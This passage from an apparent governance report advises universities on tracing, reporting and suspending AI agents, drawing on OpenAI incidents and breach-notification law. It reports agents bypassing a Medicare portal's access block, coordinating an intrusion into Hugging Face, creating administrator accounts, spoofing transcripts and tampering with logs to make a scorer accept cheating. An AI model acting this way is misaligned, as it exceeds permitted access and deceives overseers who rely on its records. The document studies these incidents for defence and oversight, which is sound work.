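The last row comes mostly from an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate closed environments, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board the agents had improvised. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's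 *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The board was on a server inside OpenAI, so Hugging Face could see the results of this cooperation but could not have counted the participants.

OpenAI had also given many of its test runs the same credential for that server. When agents share a credential, staff can see that a service was used but not which agent used it. A laboratory would have the same problem after an incident if its members and agents all used one key to a data repository.

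Investigators need to check even the operator's records. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report adds that agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, and that it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. These accounts are compatible if an agent could falsify its own transcript while OpenAI kept another record that the agent couldn't access. An investigator given only the transcripts could have believed a false one.

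The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, though the web version from Redwood Research (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the agents first used the server to leave each other messages. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

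METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. It wants investigators to be able to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people, and then to look for the cause in the models' training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. If an outside agent had entered a university's archive, the university would mainly need the narrower investigation, because it could decide what to shut down without knowing which training run had encouraged the behaviour.

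### Twelve weeks before anyone told Services Australia

The Medicare incident began with a task much closer to academic work. In an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. It went to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers and academics typically use for aggregate data. The portal blocked its access to certain information, and the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

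The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file, according to an email from OpenAI quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It also retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

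OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a difference that time zones could explain. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia. It sent an email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and first dealt with the message at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September.

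The email was about a "security vulnerability", and the staff handled it as one. They spent the next few days confirming that the weakness existed, and they rated the incident as low impact. They took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

Services Australia also reviewed its logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described, which required records from almost three months earlier. A university that kept its Microsoft sign-in records only for the standard period would no longer have records from that far back.

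The committee chair at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned that it is better to tell them early with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

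His answer leaves Australia dependent on how well each company searches its own records, and Services Australia cannot check those searches. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no such cases involving Australian government websites.

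A university could not afford a search like OpenAI's, but it could run a smaller one using the log that Wharton proposes for AI services. Staff could search the log for sites that refused an agent access and soon afterwards gave it data. Some matches would be harmless, for example when a researcher logged in after the refusal, but others might look like the Medicare case.

Later disclosures explain the delays better than they explain why the portal did not detect the agent. On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this sets neither a reporting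 rule nor a start date. Most of the detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then. It is unclear whether Altman knew, but a university should not assume that friendly contact with a vendor's executives means it will be told about an incident.

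### What would have shortened each delay

The Medicare dates below are Australian.

| Delay | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the Hugging Face attack (11 July) to attribution (20 July) | 9 days | An agent identifier that Hugging Face could look up |
| Medicare breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (12 August) | 54 days | Live monitoring at OpenAI, or an alarm at the portal |
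| Internal record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| Email to first reading (11 September) | 35.5 hours | A named contact with a phone number |
| First reading to portal offline (15 September) | Just over 4 days | A notice that clearly reported an intrusion, and authority to close the portal before confirming the flaw |
| Email to word reaching the prime minister's office (19 September) | 9 days | A list, prepared in advance, of whom to tell |

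About 88 and a half days passed between the breach and the closure of the portal. OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days (94%). A perfectly run mailbox would have saved only a day and a half, though the public criticism of the mailbox was fair.

#### Agent identifiers

An agent could send a label with each request, naming its operator and its test or task. This would have been most useful at the Medicare portal, because the agent arrived as an ordinary visitor. The portal could have recorded the label beside the refusal and again beside the files the agent opened afterwards. Services Australia would still have needed a person or software to notice the second entry, but it would then have known whom to contact.

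A label would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents reached it partly through other people's accounts and other companies' services, which might not have passed the label on. An operator can partly make up for this by publishing the server names and network addresses its agents use. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server, and with a public list it could have identified the server.

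Labels also need a digital signature, because otherwise anyone could claim to be OpenAI's agent. Some websites might block every labelled agent, which would give honest operators a reason to leave the label off. A university could start by having its approved agents send the university's name and a contact address when they visit outside sites.

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, which gave Hugging Face an advantage that Services Australia probably lacked. A university that gives outside organisations accounts on its repository could require them to label their agents and name a contact who can be reached at any hour. These conditions would not stop an agent that ignores its instructions, but the university would have someone to call when it found one.

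#### A named contact

The person who first reads a notice should have the authority to act on it. Services Australia's security team runs an operations centre around the clock, but the email went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. A university could publish a phone number for urgent reports and have its night staff check the mailbox. When its own agent has entered another institution's systems, the university should call that institution rather than rely on email alone.

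If a doctoral student's agent has opened restricted files in another university's archive, her university should begin its message with "our agent entered your archive". It should then list the times, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the files it opened or changed, and whether it still has access. It should also offer to preserve its own records. If the message starts by describing a flaw in the archive's software, the other university may spend four days testing the software first.

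Confidentiality can also delay disclosure. Services Australia's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A short delay may be reasonable while a flaw is still unfixed. A university should set an end date for any such agreement, because people whose data were in the system may need to know about the breach before both organisations have agreed on the wording.

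#### A reporting deadline

If OpenAI had been required to give notice within three days of documenting the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. By September, OpenAI had given itself six business days to publicly disclose incidents that were ready to disclose, and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August.

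A deadline of this kind starts only when the operator knows about the incident, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days. Monitoring can help operators find incidents sooner. According to Infobae, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's account of one case, but it suggests most of the wait in the Medicare case was avoidable.

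A strict deadline could also discourage an operator from looking for incidents it would then have to report. Australia's government is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time.

### Recording chains of agents

Tracing becomes harder when agents from several organisations pass a task along. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), funded by Australia's industry department, sorts such systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can act on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules, but none can act on the whole system alone. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents.

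All 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to OpenAI, so it could search their records and shut them down, but it had no control over Hugging Face's systems. Reid and colleagues study interactions between agents and ask who is in a position to act on each risk. The Medicare portal was an ordinary website, but the same question applies. Services Australia could close the portal, but only OpenAI could stop the agent.

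Suppose a laboratory's agent asks a publisher's agent to find data on hospital infections. The publisher's agent passes the search to a contractor's agent, which opens restricted files in a hospital's repository. The hospital's log shows only the contractor. To trace the request back to the laboratory, an investigator needs each organisation to have recorded who sent it, what permission came with it and where it went next. The hospital has to ask each organisation in turn, whereas staff within a single university can compare linked logs in one place, as Wharton proposes.

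Such a trail breaks easily. If each of the four organisations independently has a 90% chance of still holding its part of the record, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four do. The trail also stays complete only as long as the shortest retention period. If there were an 83-day delay, like OpenAI's, and the contractor kept its logs for 30 days, the hospital could not follow the trail beyond the contractor.

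Each agent could instead send the complete chain with its request. The hospital would have the full record in its own log, but it would also learn who was researching what, and every company in the chain would reveal its suppliers. An agent could also falsify the earlier entries unless each organisation signed its own. A reasonable compromise is to pass one random reference number through the chain and leave the details with each organisation. The hospital could quote that number when it asks for records, and it wouldn't learn about every other search.

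This only works if the organisations use the same kind of number and recognise each other's agents. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the things that controls depend on but that don't yet exist. Until they do, a university can at least ask its AI vendor whether the log shows when an agent passes work to another company's agent, and to which one.

### OpenAI's pauses

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the security test and found the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later.

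OpenAI first paused the security tests on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the server unavailable. According to OpenAI, staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. The agents set up a new message board that day. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the agents were doing with the server, so the company repaired a flaw the agents had exploited, then restarted the same behaviour when it resumed the tests.

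The second suspension went much further and took nine days to complete, in an environment that OpenAI controlled. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the active runs of the test and blocked new ones. It also cut off outside network access for the agents' research environment and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, and of the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version that it had missed.

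A university would probably miss copies too, so its staff should keep checking the logs for days after a suspension.

OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind while it strengthened its controls, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a severe problem. Under a new rule, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection.

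If the alarm had counted as severe, this rule would have changed the decision of 27 June, because staff would have had to prove the alarm false to let the test continue, and the alarm was correct. OpenAI also believes that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It reached this conclusion after the event, when it knew what to look for, so the monitoring has yet to be tested on a kind of incident OpenAI hasn't seen.

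OpenAI made all these decisions to pause without giving Services Australia or the universities that buy its products a say. A customer could hardly have made the company stop training an unreleased model, but it could have asked whether the model it was using had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion, was also on sale in a version with more safeguards. OpenAI reports that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products can reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same test. That is reassuring, although OpenAI ran the comparison itself and calls some of the results preliminary.

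A university could require the vendor to tell it whenever a model leaves its assigned task and enters an outside system, and to explain whether the university's version might do the same. It could ask for the 30-minute rule to apply to its own agents, and for the vendor to phone a named person when it pauses one. The university should also be able to have the vendor stop all the university's sessions, including those running in the background, and preserve their records. It still needs to be able to cut off its own connectors, since it may have to act before the vendor answers.

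The contract should also cover the restart. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the July outage because it had dealt with the weaknesses it knew about. A university could refuse to let its agents back into staff mailboxes until the vendor has explained both what the agents were trying to do and which flaw it has fixed.

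## What law and contracts require: notice, logs and suspension

OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. A university whose agent exposes student records may have to send its first notice the same day.

Suppose a financial aid officer at a US university asks an agent to share a folder with two colleagues. The agent creates a link that anyone can open and sends it to an outside mailing list. The folder contains loan applications, Social Security numbers and family incomes for 620 students. A colleague notices the mistake at 10:00 on Monday, 7 December 2026. The university's duties depend mainly on what the folder contains and who could open it, and very little on whether a person or an agent shared it.

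### Deadlines for one shared folder

Several of these rules apply only if the folder holds a certain kind of data, or if European data protection law covers the university.

| Rule | Who must hear | What starts the period | Deadline | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal student aid | Federal Student Aid | The university detects or suspects a breach | Same day | 7 December |
| US health institutes' terms for controlled genomic data | National Institutes of Health | The university identifies the incident | 24 hours | 8 December, 10:00 |
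| Defence contracts with the standard cyber clause | Department of Defense | The university discovers the incident | 72 hours | 10 December, 10:00 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data protection authority | The university becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours where feasible | 10 December, 10:00 |
| GDPR, Article 34 | People affected, if the risk to them is high | The university becomes aware of the breach | Without undue delay | No fixed date |
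| FTC Safeguards Rule | Federal Trade Commission | Anyone working for the university knows, except the person who committed the breach | As soon as possible, at most 30 days | 6 January |
| HIPAA | Patients and the health department | The university knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | 5 February |
| FERPA | Nobody | – | – | – |

The first deadline will probably pass before staff know who opened the link, so the first notice will have to be incomplete.

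The Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), usually called the Safeguards Rule, covers universities because they handle student loans. Colleges have had to follow its reporting requirements since 13 May 2024, according to *FTC Publishes Final Breach Reporting Requirements Under the Safeguards Rule* (2023) from EDUCAUSE, an association for IT in higher education.

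A university must report an incident in which someone acquires unencrypted customer information about at least 500 consumers without their permission. The 620 students meet that threshold. A folder on 450 students could also meet it if it included 50 parents who had applied for loans, so staff should count people rather than files. Encryption on the storage service is unlikely to remove the duty to report, because the service decrypts the files for anyone who opens the link.

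If an outsider opened the folder, the rule presumes that they acquired the data unless the university has reliable evidence that they did not. Whether the university has to report could therefore depend on having a complete access log. If the log shows that no outsider opened the link before staff closed it, the university has a good argument that it need not report, but it would have little to support that argument without the log.

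The 30 days start when any employee, officer or other agent of the university knows about the breach. If the colleague who notices on 7 December tells the security office a week later, the office has 23 days left. "Agent" here means a person who acts for the university, so an unread entry in an AI agent's log probably doesn't start the period. But under HIPAA, the US law on health records, an alert that staff should have read may start the 60-day period even if nobody read it.

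According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), an earlier proposal would have covered only incidents that affected at least 1,000 consumers and had led, or were reasonably likely to lead, to misuse. The final rule has no misuse condition, so the aid office can't avoid reporting by arguing that the people on the mailing list are unlikely to misuse the information.

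Even before anything goes wrong, the Safeguards Rule also requires a university to limit each authorised user to the customer information they need for their duties, log what authorised users do, and watch for unauthorised access. An aid office that gives an agent every student's file to answer a question about one student may have broken the first requirement, even if the agent never shares anything.

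### Student-aid reports, FERPA and the GDPR

Federal Student Aid is the US Education Department office that runs federal grants and loans. An older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions about Cybersecurity Compliance* tells universities to report a breach on the day they detect or suspect it, and gives a maximum fine of $54,789 per violation. A summary of the requirements by the Maryland Higher Education Commission adds that universities must report a breach however few records it involves, and that wrongful access by an employee counts as a breach. If the folder held records on 12 students, the university would have to report to Federal Student Aid but not to the Federal Trade Commission.

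The exact deadline is less certain than the FAQ suggests. *Cyberattacks on Higher Education Institutions Underscore Urgency of Regulatory Compliance*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, puts it at 24 hours after a university knows of the incident. The department also withdrew Federal Student Aid's *Report Each Data Breach!* (2019) almost immediately after publishing it. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the department bases the duty partly on the Student Aid Internet Gateway (SAIG) agreement. Federal Student Aid's *Protecting Student Information* (2020) explains that universities sign this agreement to take part in federal aid programmes and that it requires them to protect applicants' information from unauthorised personnel. Universities must also attest in it that they comply fully with the Safeguards Rule, according to EDUCAUSE's *New and Potential SAIG Agreement Revisions Include Safeguards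 Rule, Federal Tax Information* (2023). A short email on the same day, marked as preliminary, would satisfy either reading of the deadline.

FERPA generally forbids a university to disclose identifiable information from student records without the student's written consent. One exception allows disclosure to staff with a legitimate educational interest. No exception covers strangers on a mailing list, so the agent's link leads to a disclosure that FERPA doesn't allow. FERPA doesn't require the university to tell the students, but the university must keep a record of disclosures, which the students can ask to see.

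FERPA's main penalty, the loss of federal funds, applies to universities with a "policy or practice" of releasing records improperly. One public link created by mistake probably doesn't meet that standard, but a university would have a harder time arguing this if it knew its agents often created public links and left the agents connected.

State law is the more likely reason the students would hear about a breach. Every US state has a breach-notification statute, although the deadlines and the data covered differ. McGuireWoods notes that some states exempt institutions already subject to the federal law behind the Safeguards Rule.

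HIPAA matters if the folder came from a university hospital, but it usually excludes student health records covered by FERPA. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the university must notify the US Department of Health and Human Services at the same time as the patients. It can report smaller breaches to the department once a year. Research agreements often set shorter deadlines. The standard US defence clause gives a contractor 72 hours to report an incident affecting protected defence information, and requires it to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. A security office can't check the terms of several hundred grants in an afternoon, so the research office should record the reporting deadline beside each restricted dataset.

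If the same thing happened at a university in Sweden or Finland, GDPR Article 33 would require the university to notify the data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A public link to hundreds of families' incomes would hardly qualify for that exception. The university could send details as it learned them.

The GDPR also defines a breach more broadly than the Safeguards Rule, including the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure. An agent that deleted the only copy of the aid folder could trigger an Article 33 notice in Europe, but the Safeguards Rule would require no report because nobody had acquired the data.

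### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the rules above, Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires a university to stop the agent, but only if the act classes the system as high-risk. The article applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and universities will often be deployers.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior administrator who is allowed to watch the agent but not to switch it off would not meet this standard.

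Deployers must also keep the logs that the system automatically generates for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. That would have covered the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's notice. But a university that cannot obtain the vendor's logs has no duty to keep them. The duty also doesn't cover other systems' records, so under Article 26 the mail system's log and Microsoft's sign-in log could expire after a month.

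If the university has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. This goes further than the University of Arizona's power to end one agent's work, because every office using the same product for that purpose might have to stop. After a serious incident, the university must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

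The duty to suspend in Article 26 refers to use "in accordance with the instructions", so a university could argue that the duty doesn't apply to an agent that staff used against the vendor's advice, but that would be a poor reason to leave the agent running. The article sets no test for restarting the system.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start date for high-risk education and employment uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the text of Article 26.

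For systems already in use before December 2027, the duties generally apply only once the system's design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which include many European universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would be a significant change. Vendors do this often, so a university that relies on the exemption could lose it through an update it did not ask for.

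### Is a mailbox agent high-risk?

Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses. In education, these are deciding who is given access or admitted, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. In employment, they include recruiting, deciding on working terms, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating people at work.

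The table applies these categories to tasks a university might give an agent. It relies mainly on examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The final version could differ.

| Task | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find travel receipts in a mailbox | Not high-risk | Not an Annex III use |
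| Answer general questions about admission | Not high-risk | Gives information and influences no decision |
| Index and translate application files | Exempt | Only prepares for a human assessment |
| Average marks that a teacher has given | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Decide scholarship eligibility from family income | High-risk | Determines access to education |
| Propose marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk | Evaluates learning outcomes |
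| Rank job applicants | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |

An ordinary mailbox agent is therefore not high-risk, and neither is the aid office's agent if it only organises and shares files. If the aid office's agent also worked out which students qualified for a scholarship, Article 26 would apply from December 2027. That office could then have to suspend its agent over a public link, while another office would have no such duty over the same kind of link.

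A university can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work between agents. If one agent extracts family incomes and a second ranks the applicants, the European Commission would assess the two together. Having a person approve the result doesn't change the class either. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, makes the same point about employment tools that materially influence a decision.

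A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because the class depends on the purpose its provider intended. Suppose a vendor sells an agent for office work under terms that rule out high-risk uses, and an aid officer types "rank these applicants by need". Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. Under the 2026 amendments, a vendor that has clearly ruled out such a change does not have to hand over its technical documentation. It isn't settled whether a single prompt can change a system's purpose, so a university should give staff a list of forbidden tasks before they use the agent.

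Some tools for detecting agents may themselves be high-risk. Software that analyses typing and mouse movements to find agents in an online exam would probably count as monitoring students during a test. According to the draft, checking submitted homework for plagiarism does not count. A system that monitors how staff use their computers could fall under the employment category if it also evaluates the staff.

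### What to require of an AI supplier

These laws leave many practical details to the contract. The Safeguards Rule requires universities to choose suppliers that can protect customer information, bind them by contract to do so and reassess them periodically, but it doesn't say how quickly a supplier must report an incident. The GDPR requires a supplier that processes data for a university to notify it of a breach "without undue delay", but doesn't set a limit in hours.

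The contract should set a deadline for the supplier to notify the university of an incident. Twenty-four hours after the supplier suspects one is reasonable, because the university needs time to prepare its own notices. The Safeguards Rule also treats what a university's "other agent" knows as known to the university, and a regulator could argue that this includes a supplier acting on the university's behalf. On that reading, if the supplier waited 25 days to report an incident, the university would have only five of its 30 days left to give notice.

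The university also needs the supplier's logs to write those notices, because the Federal Trade Commission asks for the types of information involved, the dates and the number of people affected. The contract could require the supplier to provide its records of the agent's tool calls within a day of a request and to keep them for at least six months, or longer during an investigation. It should also give the university the right to export them. Under Article 26 a university is responsible only for logs it controls, and without that right the supplier could withhold them.

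The contract should also set a time limit for the supplier to help revoke an agent's access. The supplier should delete the access tokens it holds within, say, 15 minutes of a phone call and confirm the deletion in writing. The university could test this once a year with an account that contains only invented data.

Many US universities begin a purchase with the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a standard questionnaire about a supplier's security and privacy. It covers incident response, logging and access control, and recent versions also cover AI. The answers are the supplier's own description of its practices, and a supplier may answer that it has an incident response plan without promising to notify the university of an incident. The university should therefore attach the answers to the contract and separately add deadlines for notice.

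A small college may not be able to change a large vendor's terms, but it can still decide which data the service may access. The University of Maine System's *Policies & Guidelines* permits student records in the university's ChatGPT Edu workspace because its agreement with OpenAI incorporates a data protection agreement. The permission doesn't cover personal accounts or the university's separate business workspace. It also excludes Social Security numbers and financial information regulated under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, unless the security office and the data's owners have approved it.

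Under Maine's rule, an agent in ChatGPT Edu should never have opened the aid folder, even though the folder also contains student records covered by FERPA. An aid officer could easily miss this by stopping at the sentence that permits student records. The rule would work better if software kept agents out of the folder.

Retention terms can also differ between approved services. Maine keeps chats with Google's Gemini for 18 months, and users can't delete them individually. An investigator would have plenty of time to find out what an officer asked for, but any student data in the chat would be kept just as long.

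### Two weeks after the Canvas attack

A breach in May 2026 at the company behind Canvas showed how little a university may know when its supplier holds the evidence. Colorado State University's *Canvas Restored; CSU monitoring potential national data breach* (2026) contains the university's dated notices, which don't attribute the attack to an AI agent.

On 6 May, Colorado State announced a security incident at Instructure, the owner of Canvas. It could tell users that the incident had not exposed their passwords, because the university manages those itself. Canvas became unavailable the next day, and by evening the university was describing a national outage and a ransomware attack. Canvas was available again by early afternoon on 8 May.

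Finding out what had happened took much longer. On 20 May, the university still had "limited visibility into the specific circumstances" and was waiting for findings from Instructure and its outside investigators. It believed any loss of data was minimal and probably confined to material in use during the disruption. It also warned that details might never become public because of confidentiality constraints.

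The notices don't show that Colorado State missed a legal deadline, or that the incident involved data it would have had to report. If another university had learned on 6 May that the attack had exposed customer information, it would have had to report to Federal Student Aid that day and send a GDPR notice by 9 May, both without knowing which students' data the attackers had taken. On 20 May, it would still have had 16 days to notify the Federal Trade Commission.

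A contract could prevent some of this. It should state that confidentiality terms, including those the supplier agrees with investigators or insurers, never stop the supplier from giving the university the facts it needs for a legal notice. It could also require daily updates, even when nothing has changed, until the supplier can say whose data was involved.

Universities should also keep their own evidence. If an agent reaches Canvas through a university gateway such as the one Wharton proposes, the university can list which courses and data categories the agent read, even while Canvas is down. It can also cut off the agent's connection without waiting for Instructure. The university still couldn't tell what an intruder had taken from inside Canvas.

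### Departures nobody has to report

All the notification laws in the folder case apply only to certain kinds of data. An agent can act outside its assigned task and do real damage without touching data of those kinds.

| What the agent does | Safeguards Rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gives outsiders 620 students' financial records | Report | Report |
| Deletes the only copy of those records | No report | Report, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
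| Shares them, but complete logs show that no outsider opened them | Probably no report | Record internally, probably no report |
| Deletes a colleague's simulation results | No report | No report |
| Enters another university's archive and reads files without personal data | No report | No report |

Article 26 would cover the last two rows only if the agent was part of a high-risk system. A research contract might cover them, and entering the archive might also break a computer-misuse law. But the university running the agent may have no general duty to tell the archive's owner. The Medicare portal case was similar, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patients' records.

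Even the reports that universities send may contain little information about agents. The Federal Trade Commission requires a general description of the event but doesn't require the university to mention that an AI agent caused it. Regulators therefore can't use these reports to count such incidents or to notice that the same product has failed at several colleges.

One way to close the gap would be a duty to report AI incidents whatever data they involve. Australia's government has agreed to consider mandatory reporting. Broad reporting has already caused some difficulties in the United States. According to ZwillGen, the Education Department held that universities must report any actual or suspected data breach, even one unrelated to student aid.

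EDUCAUSE objected in 2018 to how the department enforced this. Federal Student Aid had sent formal letters to university presidents based on unconfirmed media reports, bypassing the contacts named in its own agreements. In some letters, it demanded details of the university's security down to individual machines. Sending a short form to a named contact would address many of these objections. EDUCAUSE also opposed the Federal Trade Commission's decision to publish breach reports, although it expected too few reports for publication to cause much trouble.

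With agents, the number of reports could be a more serious problem. Even at a departure rate of 1%, a university whose staff delegate 10,000 tasks in a 15-week term would have more than one incident every working day. Most would be minor, such as a receipt filed in the wrong folder, and an authority that received them from every university would struggle to find the serious ones. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring fewer reports of personal data breaches. Its proposal would extend the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and require a notice to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

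A departure from a task is also hard to define. A professor and a vendor could reasonably disagree about whether "clean up the receipts" covered moving the original emails to Deleted Items. A legal duty would need a test that doesn't depend on knowing what she privately meant.

A narrower rule could depend on whose property the agent affected. The operator would have to tell the owner within 72 hours if its agent entered a system, opened restricted files or destroyed data without the owner's permission. It would record lesser incidents internally, as GDPR Article 33 already requires for every breach of personal data, and authorities could ask to see the record. Under this rule, the operator would have to tell the archive's owner about the intrusion and the colleague about her simulation results, but it would only have to record the misfiled receipt.

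Such a rule would still miss any incident the operator never detects. But universities could adopt it without new legislation, by writing it into their own policies for colleagues' data and their agreements for sharing repositories and research computers.
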